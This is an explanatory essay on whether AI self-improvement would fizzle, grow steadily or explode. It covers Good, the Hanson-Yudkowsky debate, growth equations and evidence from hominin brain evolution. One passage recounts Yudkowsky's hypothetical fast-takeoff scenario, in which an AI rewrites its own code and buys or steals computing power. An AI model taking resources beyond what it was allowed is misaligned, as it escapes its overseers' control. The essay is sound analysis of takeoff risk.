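# Returns on Cognitive Investment and the Case for a Fast AI Takeoff

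## The claim that intelligence can pay for more intelligence

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design machines that are better designers, which in turn design better ones, until the best machines are far more capable than any person. The idea dates from about 1960. It now matters in practice because AI companies use their own systems to help build the next ones. Whether the process would accelerate, continue slowly or stop depends on how large a further gain each gain in ability makes possible.

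### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the argument its standard form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that people would never need to invent anything again.

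Good's premises do not guarantee the intelligence explosion that he says would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of design ability, its successor scores 110, the next two score 115 and 117.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none reaches 120. Suppose instead that each machine scores 10% higher than its designer. The scores then pass 200 at the eighth redesign and 1,000 at the twenty-fifth, and they keep growing without limit. Good's premises fit both cases. The outcome depends on how much each round improves the design, and the pace also depends on whether a round takes a week or ten years.

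In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed, without arguing for it, that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one with that of a human baby would cost many times as much. Going from there to "the baby Newton and better" would then add only a small percentage to the cost. People could teach that machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one. Much depends on the small percentage, which implies that near the human level a little more spending buys a lot more ability.

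In a footnote, Good considered the opposite possibility, that a brain above a certain size might face insurmountable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are, but he preferred anatomical explanations, such as that a much larger head would make its owner top-heavy. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

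### Returns, reinvestment and takeoff

Economists call the missing quantity the marginal return on an input, meaning the extra output from one more unit of that input while the others stay fixed. A bakery with one oven gets a lot more bread by adding a second baker but hardly any more by adding a sixth, who mostly waits for the oven. The marginal return on bakers falls even if the sixth is as skilled as the second.

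Cognitive investment means spending computing power, time or research effort on making a mind, natural or artificial, more capable. A child who spends a summer learning to read is making a cognitive investment. Cognitive reinvestment means using the ability gained from one improvement to make the next, as when the same child reads a book about how to study and then learns mathematics faster. People do this all their lives, but only within limits, because studying doesn't give them bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI system's program and hardware can both be changed, so it might escape those limits.

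Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "FOOM", lasts anywhere from days to about a year. A takeoff lasting thirty years would be slow.

### The 2008 debate

The best-known argument over takeoff took place on a blog in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Their posts fill most of a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

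Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He compared it to Douglas Engelbart's team, which had tried something similar. In 1968 the team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and Engelbart intended these tools to help the team make better ones. They did not make the team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights that useful tools need, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

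Yudkowsky thought the comparison with Engelbart missed what was new. An AI that rewrote its own program would change the thing doing the improving, whereas Engelbart's loop ran through human brains that stayed the same. Natural selection, too, had improved animals for aeons while the process itself hardly changed. He compared the AI's self-improvement to using the return on a bond to buy more bonds, rather than just collecting a steady return. He argued that such a process should either fade quickly or accelerate rapidly, because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

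Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In a real economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. Based on past transitions, he did expect the world economy to grow much faster at some point in the next century, but he doubted that a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. He thought AI systems would improve mostly by accumulating knowledge that many developers share, whereas Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how to design a mind would matter most.

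This dispute about a lone project is separate from the one about returns, though the two men often argued both at once. Large returns could let a whole industry advance quickly with no firm far in front, and small returns would limit every firm's progress.

They also differed over how much growth the claim involved. Hanson took it to be more than twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that it would take some years to push an AI to the critical point. The AI would then grow by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), and by more after that. He wrote that even a rise that took two years would be enough for his argument.

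Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how the AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the case for a gradual takeoff and defined it more precisely. Christiano expects world output to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every twenty-five years, so even a "slow" takeoff can mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

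### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the quarrel into a research problem. He named returns on cognitive reinvestment as the key issue and complained that hardly anyone had treated it formally. He wanted each side to write down a curve showing how much ability a given amount of computing power or research effort buys, precisely enough that historical evidence could contradict it. He asked how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could in the world as it stands, setting aside whether governments would step in or the AI might prefer to improve slowly. He did not predict when an intelligence explosion would happen. The philosopher David Chalmers had already named the premise Good left out. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence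 of the systems it can design.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. When k is below one the reaction dies away, and when k is above one it keeps climbing. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If all the neutrons had been immediate, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky used k only as shorthand for the return on a round of reinvestment, where the speed of growth also depends on the delay between rounds.

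If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this outcome comes from computer science. On most interesting tasks, equal steps up in performance require exponentially growing amounts of computing power, because the number of possibilities to search is exponentially large and the easiest improvements are found first. An AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself then gets back something like the logarithm of w. In base ten, a million units of work return 6, and reinvesting those 6 along with the original million returns 6.0000026, which is almost no gain. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an artificial version of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies get only a little more done than one, and human workers remain cheaper. Yudkowsky had already replied in 2008 that logarithmic returns are characteristic of crude methods.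 The chess computer Deep Blue searched through raw sequences of moves, while Garry Kasparov searched through the regularities of the game, and a mind that searches as Kasparov did may get far more out of extra effort.

With k slightly above one, there is an "intelligence combustion". The evidence for this view is the world economy, which is full of clever people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or exploding. On this view, moving from human brains to computer chips gives no reason to expect anything different. A single AI would also contribute very little compared with more than seven billion people. Growth would speed up gradually as AI became cheaper and took on more of the world's mental work. It might speed up a great deal. Yudkowsky cites a forecast by Hanson in which the economy's doubling time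 falls to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky also attributes the general view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above one and short delays between rounds. Yudkowsky thought this outcome most likely, for two reasons. First, human evolution shows no sign that gains in intelligence become steeply harder to achieve, as the fizzle requires. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and returned to it at length. Second, farming, science and computers all brought large gains even though nobody could use those gains to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could, so its growth should be much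 faster than humanity's.

In the scenario for this outcome, the AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals computing power, since neither requires waiting for a new chip factory. By the time those gains run out, it can solve problems such as predicting the structure of proteins, and it goes on to molecular nanotechnology. Protein structure prediction is no longer a convincing milestone, because DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, largely solved it without any takeoff. The argument about returns does not depend on that milestone, however, and Yudkowsky himself allowed that the link from each argument to its scenario was open to dispute.

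### Why the question is live in 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote, no AI system did any noticeable part of AI research. By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development on models, under human supervision, up from none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, said "We are not there yet" about the further step of a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy.

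Even if AI did nearly all research, progress would still fizzle out if each round of work yielded less than the last. Automation changes the size of the investment, not the return on it. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The September 2026 paper, whose authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, lists diminishing returns to research labour among the frictions this workforce would face, but says preliminary evidence suggests it could overcome them.

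Direct measurements of AI research cover only a few years, so much of the argument still draws on older evidence from human evolution and economics. Human evolution is the only process known to have turned lesser minds into minds like ours, but natural selection is blind and works very differently from an engineer. Economics has long records of what investment and research produce, but human brains stayed essentially the same throughout, so the records contain no case of intelligence being used to produce greater intelligence.

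## Kinds of returns, and when reinvestment speeds up

"Returns" has at least four meanings in this debate, so two people can agree on every fact about an AI's progress and still disagree about whether its returns are diminishing. A chess program that needs ten times the computing power for each equal gain in rating has diminishing returns in one of these senses, but this doesn't imply that an AI that improves itself would slow down.

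### Four meanings of "returns"

Increasing marginal returns means each further unit of an input adds more output than the one before it. In the bakery with one oven, this would happen if the second baker added 100 loaves a day and the third added 120, perhaps because three people can divide the work better than two.

Buying a second oven has a different effect. It raises the marginal return on bakers, but each baker still adds less than the last. With one oven, for example, the third, fourth and fifth bakers might add 60, 30 and 10 loaves, while with two ovens they might add 90, 70 and 50. Yudkowsky relied on an effect like this when he wrote that extra hardware makes better algorithms more valuable to an AI. That could be true even if hardware and algorithms both had steeply diminishing returns.

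Studies of research usually measure how much output grows as effort grows. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) defines the returns to research and development by how much software efficiency rises when the research input doubles. The return is 1 if efficiency also doubles, and 2 if it quadruples. When the input is all the effort that people have ever put in, this number is the return on research, or r. Suppose r is 1 and a team of fixed size has finished its first ten years of work. The team needs another ten years to double the software's efficiency, then twenty years to double it again and forty for the doubling after that, because each doubling takes as much work as everything before it.

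The argument for a fast takeoff also requires that gains put back into research make the next gains come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even though outside inputs, such as human researchers and computer chips, stay fixed. If the team consists of AI systems and doubles in size each time the software's efficiency doubles, then with r at 1, the doublings now take ten years each. With r at 2, they take about 4.1 years, then 2.9, then 2.1. This is why Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* asks whether the actual return on software research is above or below 1.

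### How fast the doublings come

Let A be an AI's capability in some agreed unit, and suppose that it improves at a rate proportional to A raised to a power m:

dA/dt = c × A^m

The constant c sets the overall pace. Economists often start from equations of this form, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works out what they imply for AI.

The value of m determines whether doublings get longer or shorter. Going from 2 to 4 covers twice the distance of going from 1 to 2. Capability is twice as high at each matching point, so the rate of improvement is 2^m times as high. The second doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^m, or 2^(1 − m), times as long as the first, and the same ratio holds between any doubling and the next. If the first doubling takes a year, the doubling times are as follows:

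| m | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for twenty doublings (about 1,000,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same length | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

When m is 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 7.7 years. On a graph, capability rises towards a vertical line at that point, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. Some limit would prevent that, but the equation might still describe much of the growth beforehand.

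Progress also continues when m is below 1. At 0.8, capability eventually grows roughly as the fifth power of time, so each year adds more than the last, although the percentage gain shrinks. Cunningham and colleagues label everything below 1 "fizzling out", but that sounds too final for a range in which capability can still improve a thousandfold in twenty years. Capability rises in a straight line only when m is 0, and the yearly gains shrink only when m is below 0.

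Growth can also accelerate forever while capability stays finite on every date. Ord's main example is a rate proportional to A times the logarithm of A. Capability then grows like the sequence 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, in which each number is the square of the one before, so the percentage gains keep rising. This could happen if progress depended on the number of AI researchers and each of them became slightly more productive as the population grew. For this reason, Ord warns against reading too much into a short run of data. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be acceleration, but it would not show that a singularity was coming. The value of m can also change, so a value above 1 over one stretch of progress is only limited evidence about the next.

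### Acceleration from diminishing returns

Progress can sustain its own acceleration even when each input has diminishing marginal returns. Suppose the rate of progress equals research effort to the power 0.8, multiplied by existing capability to the power 0.5. Doubling effort alone raises the rate by 74%, and doubling capability alone raises it by 41%, so both inputs have diminishing returns.

If AI systems do the research, we can assume that effort is proportional to capability. This is natural if capability means efficiency, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling capability then also doubles effort, so the rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.74 × 1.41, or about 2.46. That is 2 to the power 1.3, so m is 1.3 and each doubling takes about 19% less time than the one before. Capability also has the same role here as the second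 oven, since quadrupling it doubles what each unit of effort achieves, while effort itself continues to have diminishing returns.

Increasing marginal returns don't guarantee acceleration either. Suppose later improvements were so much harder to find that the rate of progress was effort to the power 1.5, divided by capability. At any given capability, each extra unit of effort would add more than the last. But if effort were again proportional to capability, m would be only 0.5, and each doubling of capability would take about 41% longer than the one before.

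Cunningham and colleagues give a general rule that progress accelerates whenever 1% more capability brings more than 1% more progress in total. They calculate this total from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed. Elasticities multiply along a chain of causes, and separate chains add together. In the accelerating example, 1% more capability brings 1% more effort, which brings 0.8% more progress. The extra capability also brings 0.5% more progress directly, so the total is 1.3%.

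Acceleration depends on effort keeping up with capability. If 1% more capability brought only 0.5% more effort, the total would be 0.4 plus 0.5, or 0.9, and the doublings would get longer instead of shorter. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper that Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote with a co-author, one commenter objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied by imagining a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher. The copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and think of new ones, while a company hiring ordinary people would soon have to settle for candidates less able than Ava. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but expected a company made up entirely of Avas to share all her blind spots. Neither had a measurement of how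 much the hundredth or the millionth copy would add.

### Logarithms and chip speeds

Yudkowsky's 2013 report contains one calculation in which self-improvement stalls immediately and another in which it reaches infinity in three years. The calculations differ mainly in their assumptions about how ability relates to work.

In the calculation that stalls, a million units of work return 6 points of ability, and reinvesting those 6 adds almost nothing. It stalls because the returns are logarithmic and because it assumes that one point of ability is worth only one unit of work. Suppose instead that every tenfold increase in work adds one point of ability, and that every point of ability lets the AI do ten times as much work. The returns are still logarithmic, but each round of reinvestment now adds as much ability as the last. If a point let the AI do twenty times as much work, each round would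 add more than the last.

The stalling calculation also treats the work as a single batch. An AI that kept working at a steady pace would keep improving, though extremely slowly. If it had gained one point by year 10, it would gain its second by year 100 and its third by year 1,000.

The other calculation starts from chips whose speed doubles every 18 months while human researchers think at a constant speed. Then the researchers become programs that run on the chips. The next doubling takes 18 months and makes the researchers twice as fast. The doubling after that still takes 18 months of their own time, but only 9 months on the calendar. The next takes 4.5 months, and the total never exceeds 36 months. This is the case where m is 2 in the equation above. Chip speed counts once because chips improve by percentages, and again because faster chips make researchers faster.

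The argument is older than Yudkowsky's report. As Ord recounts, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a version in 1985, and the roboticist Hans Moravec later found that a singularity doesn't require chip speeds to grow exponentially. It would still occur if the second generation of chips were 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... has a finite sum. If the speeds were only 2, 3 and 4 times the original, the sum would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

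The chip calculation assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thinking, that nothing except thinking takes time, and that the researchers move onto each new chip immediately and never run into a physical limit. But Yudkowsky noted that Intel had put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips. If each doubling needed 50% more thinking than the last, the doublings would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and so on, for a total of 72 months. If each needed twice as much thinking, every doubling would take 18 months and nothing would accelerate. By Yudkowsky's account, Intel's investment had grown more slowly than the power of its chips, which would favour acceleration. But new chips also need factories, and faster thinking does not speed up physical steps in building them, such as waiting for concrete to set.

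Yudkowsky took the 36-month calculation as a hint that research should go substantially faster once researchers can speed up their own thinking, not as a forecast. He argued that if research got harder fast enough to prevent this, human engineers could never have kept chip speeds growing exponentially. This argument is weaker because the number of engineers and their budgets also grew, which may have kept some of the rising difficulty from showing up in chip speeds.

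### Why the length of a round matters

How quickly capability grows depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on its yield, as Yudkowsky's reactor comparison illustrates. Each neutron in Fermi's reactor led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the number of neutrons took about 1,156 rounds to double. The doubling took two minutes, so the average round lasted about a tenth of a second.

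Most neutrons were far quicker than that, but they produced only 0.9946 new ones each, so the reaction would have died away without the few late neutrons. It could therefore grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. An AI company might be in a similar position if its quick software improvements could not quite sustain themselves and the process depended on slower improvements, such as new chips.

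The reactor is a poor model of acceleration, though, and Yudkowsky did not intend it as an argument by analogy. When k is constant and every round takes the same time, any k above one gives steady exponential growth, which corresponds to an m of 1. A nuclear bomb, with a k of perhaps 2.3, multiplies its neutrons far faster than Fermi's reactor did, but its doubling time is also constant. Doublings get shorter only if k rises from round to round or the rounds take less time.

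An investment with small returns can outgrow one with larger returns if its returns can be reinvested sooner. Yudkowsky compared an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows 1.001-fold in an hour. Compounded over a year, the hourly gain comes to about 6,300-fold. This is partly why the AI in his scenario starts with its own code.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that equations like the one above leave it out because they treat feedback as instantaneous. If a round can never be shorter than some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. But if rounds shorten quickly enough, capability can grow without limit in a finite time even if each round adds the same amount. For example, an AI that gained one point per round, in rounds of a year, six months, three months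 and so on, would pass every finite score within two years.

Ord thinks rounds probably have a minimum length. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements soon. Ord suggests that growth might speed up while AI takes over research from people, settle into a fast exponential once rounds stop getting shorter, and later level off. Even so, progress could be dangerously fast. If automation made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, every year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

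### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) tried to specify what Good's argument requires of each round of design. Under his proportionality thesis, a designer that is 10% more intelligent can produce a design at least 10% more intelligent. He allowed that the thesis could fail, for instance if the percentage gain halved with each generation.

The thesis is about rounds and does not mention time. Chalmers also had to assume that AI systems would run on hardware much faster than the brain before he could conclude that superintelligence would arrive soon. In his view, an explosion in speed and an explosion in intelligence could each happen without the other.

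Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small difference in design ability separated someone who could design a computer from someone who would design nothing of importance. This comparison is weak evidence for a proportion, because no common scale measures both a person's ability and the value of an invention, and Turing also had training and colleagues that most people lack.

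Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle to the thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered that his argument defined each step as a gain of at least a fixed size. That meets the objection logically, but it leaves open whether steps of that size would keep coming. Chalmers agreed that his case might largely depend on this and was disappointed that none of the commentators had examined the thesis. Thorstad has since argued, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, that the growth assumptions behind Chalmers's case lack adequate support.

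A teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley offered Chalmers a parallel argument. A "superteacher" would be better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The argument has the same form as Good's, but few people would believe it. A teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limits. AI design may well differ in both respects, but showing that requires evidence about AI design.

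### Intelligence has no natural unit

Describing something as "10% more intelligent" requires a scale for intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Chess ratings show how much the choice of scale matters. Elo points, the standard measure of chess strength, are a logarithmic measure of a more basic quantity, the odds of beating a given opponent. Each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten.

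Suppose a program gains 600 Elo points each time its computing power rises tenfold. Going from 1 unit of computing power to 10 adds about 67 points per unit, and going from 10 to 100 adds fewer than 7. Over the same two steps, its odds of beating a fixed opponent, if they start even, rise from 1 to about 32 and then to 1,000. That is a gain of about 3.4 per unit in the first step and 10.8 in the second. The same program therefore shows diminishing returns when measured in Elo points and increasing returns when measured in odds.

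Claims that intelligence has increasing marginal returns, or that it grows faster than exponentially, therefore mean little until someone names the scale. Exponential growth on one scale, for example, is linear growth on the logarithm of that scale. Chalmers conceded that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. He proposed using only measures that match ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough. He also gave a version of the argument that does not use the concept of intelligence. In that version, he starts from any ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and asks which other abilities would rise with it.

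The choice of scale does not affect which of two systems is more capable or when an AI first does a particular job. Forecasters can therefore predict a fast takeoff by naming two achievements, one at human level and one far beyond it, and estimating the time between them.

Ord adds that a singularity on one scale is also a singularity on any other, provided that neither scale has a maximum. If one does, the result can be much less dramatic. For example, an AI's average time between mistakes could rise to infinity while its share of correct answers rose only to 100%. Ord thinks the measure used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is somewhat like this. METR tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, which could become infinite even if the AI still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

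The strength of a whole feedback loop also doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capability, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If we stretch the scale so that better algorithms appear to raise capability by twice as many per cent, each per cent of capability then appears to raise research output by half as much, and the two changes cancel. They cancel because the loop starts and ends with algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power an AI needs to reach a given level of capability. Computing power, unlike intelligence, can be counted in standard units.

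Many recent models track efficiency for this reason, but this limits what they can predict. Ord describes the result as a "labour explosion", in which the same chips do more and more AI work of a given quality. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he warns that even unlimited computing power might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks where no program can check the quality of answers.

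## What the growth of the human brain shows about returns

Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, they grew from 450 cm³ in *Australopithecus*, about the size of a great ape's, to between 1,350 and 1,500 cm³ in *Homo sapiens* and Neanderthals. A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy at rest. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection would not have favoured an organ that uses so much energy if extra thinking had brought our ancestors little. His argument is evidence about returns, but weaker evidence than it seems, because natural selection can favour a larger brain even if each extra gram is worth less than the last.

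### Why a more efficient brain might shrink

Yudkowsky began with a rule about budgets. If a family benefits more from the last dollar it spends on food than from the last dollar it spends on clothes, it should move money from clothes to food until the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit. An animal's organs also share a limited budget, in this case of energy. If a little more energy would add more surviving offspring when used by the immune system instead of the brain, animals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would leave more descendants. After many generations, the last unit of energy should add about the same fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) in every organ.

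Suppose a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, the way its neurons process information, so that the brain can do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If the animal already outwits every deer it hunts, more thinking won't get it more meat. Selection should then favour a smaller brain, which leaves the saved energy for other uses.

The brain should also shrink if extra neurons add hardly any thinking, perhaps because one part of the brain is very hard to enlarge. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a meal that needs one bun and one hot dog. Each bun takes 1 unit of work, but the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second takes 2, the third takes 3 and so on. Nine meals take 9 units for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs, or 54 in total. Even if a machine made the buns so that they took no work, 54 units would not be enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs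 take 55.

The human brain grew over the course of evolution and is now about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that larger brains had let humans think significantly more, and that they had significantly more offspring as a result. He also concluded that better algorithms had raised the marginal return on brain tissue, so natural selection favored having more of it.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Suppose a family runs a lamp for three hours an evening at 10 cents an hour, which costs 30 cents. If they switch to a lamp that costs 5 cents an hour and keep the same habits, they pay 15 cents. If the lower price leads them to light other rooms too, and they use eight lamp-hours an evening, they pay 40 cents. Spending rises only if people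 respond strongly enough to the lower price, and a family whose rooms were already as bright as they liked would save money. Even if the family spends more, the eighth hour of light is worth less to them than the first.

### A brain that quadruples under diminishing returns

The same thing can happen to a brain. Let B be its size, and suppose that

fitness = a√B − cB

Here a measures how much thinking adds to the number of offspring, and c is the number of offspring lost for each unit of brain. Because of the square root, returns diminish at every size, and one more unit of brain adds about a/(2√B) offspring, which falls as B rises. Selection should enlarge the brain until this gain equals c, which happens when B = (a/2c)².

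If a is 4 and c is 1, the best size is 4. Suppose better algorithms double a to 8. At size 4, another unit of brain now adds about 2 units of fitness and still takes away 1, so a larger brain increases fitness. The gain from another unit falls to about 1.33 at size 9 and to 1 at size 16, where growth stops. The brain has quadrupled in size, even though each added unit contributed less than the one before.

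Better algorithms raised the marginal return at every brain size, but that return still falls as the brain grows. The fossils are therefore evidence that the curve shifted up, but not that marginal returns increase with size. If each added unit of brain had brought more benefit than the last and been no harder to support, there would have been no best size, and brains would have kept growing until something else stopped them.

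Halving c has the same effect on the best size as doubling a. With a at 4 and c at 0.5, the best size is again 16. The value of c depends on how hard it is to find the energy to run brain tissue, so a richer diet would lower c. Our ancestors' brains could therefore have quadrupled in size because of a better diet, even if their neural algorithms had not improved.

The result also depends on how steeply returns diminish. In this table, the benefit of a larger brain follows three different curves, and each column changes one thing:

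| Benefit of brain size | Half the tissue does the same thinking | Thinking is worth twice as much | Tissue costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises as the square root of B | best size doubles | quadruples | quadruples |
| Rises as the logarithm of B | stays the same | doubles | doubles |
| Approaches a maximum, with a shortfall proportional to 1/B | shrinks by 29% | grows by 41% | grows by 41% |

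The first column of changes matches Yudkowsky's example of a brain that needs 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. If these were the only changes, the brain's growth would rule out logarithmic returns, at least for the whole chain from brain size to offspring. That would count against the intelligence fizzle, which depends on such returns. But if thinking became more valuable or energy became easier to obtain, brains would have grown under all three curves, and we can't tell from skulls which kind of change happened.

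Yudkowsky had a separate reason to believe that algorithms improved. Strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have taken much less time. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that brains grew because algorithms improved. The two explanations are also hard to separate, since smarter hunters get more food. Yudkowsky himself wrote that we learn "very little quantitatively" from the fourfold growth about what a larger brain would achieve with its algorithms unchanged.

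### What made larger brains worth their cost

Biologists disagree about what our ancestors gained from the extra thinking. Some stress finding food, others dealing with rivals and allies, and others learning from one another.

To compare these explanations, González-Forero and Gardner's *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* models the energy budget of a female over her lifetime. She divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses part of its share to learn and remember skills, which she uses to get more energy. She may face a challenge from nature by herself or with a partner, compete against one other individual, or join a partner in competing against another pair. For each mix of these challenges, the researchers looked for a pattern of growth that no rare mutant could outcompete. They then searched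 for the mix whose predicted brain and body came closest to those of an adult woman.

The model fit best when 60 per cent of the challenges a female faced were ecological, meaning she faced them alone against nature, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per cent were competition between groups, and almost none were competition between individuals. The resulting brain weighs 1.28 kg, close to the observed 1.31 kg. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a female can rely on her partner's skills instead of developing her own. González-Forero and Gardner concluded that ecological challenges had driven the growth of the human brain. However, the percentages are the values that make the model fit, and nobody has measured how our ancestors divided their time.

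Human-sized brains evolved in the model only if returns to skill also diminished slowly, with each new skill improving a young female's ability to get energy by just a little less than the one before. Ecological challenges alone produced brains about the size of a late *Homo erectus*'s when this benefit fell off steeply, and the size of a Neanderthal's when it fell off gently. The researchers suggested that culture might explain the difference, because a child who can learn from a whole community does not run out of useful things to learn so soon.

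In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled culture directly. They assumed that larger brains are a greater burden on an animal but can hold more useful knowledge, which helps it survive or reproduce. Their simulation began with 50 groups of 10 individuals, who could learn by themselves or from others and move between groups. Each individual's chance of survival depended on its brain size and knowledge.

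Larger brains evolved where the return on knowledge was higher. Under a narrow range of conditions, growth was also self-reinforcing, as knowledge built up over generations and favoured larger brains that were better at learning from others, which allowed still more knowledge to build up. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, also found this kind of feedback plausible in simulations. The process can also reverse, and brains would shrink if individuals copied one another less accurately or lost access to what others knew. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect brains to grow in response to both information and calories, which means changes in both a and c in the worked example.

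Rivalry can also start a runaway process. Gavrilets and Vose, in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males learned social strategies and used them to compete for mates. Very little happened for thousands of generations, because a male needed both the ability to learn strategies and the capacity to store them, and either one alone was a disadvantage. Once both had appeared and males were learning from one another, mental abilities rose rapidly in what the researchers called a "cognitive explosion". The rise ended when the disadvantages of a larger brain prevented any further increase.

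González-Forero and Gardner, by contrast, found that arms races in their model did not produce stable human-sized brains. Both models show what could happen under their assumptions, not what did happen. But Gavrilets and Vose's result does show that a period of runaway growth can occur even when there is a limit not far above it.

### Whether selection favoured brain size at all

A later version of the energy model seems to threaten the basis of Yudkowsky's argument. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) modeled brain size over both evolutionary time and each individual's growth. In the model, adult brains evolved from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, but selection acted directly only on the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, which determined fertility, and not on brain size. Brains became larger because mutations that enlarged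 them also tended to increase the number of these follicles later in life. That link arose when females lived in a challenging environment and continued to benefit from learning, possibly because of culture.

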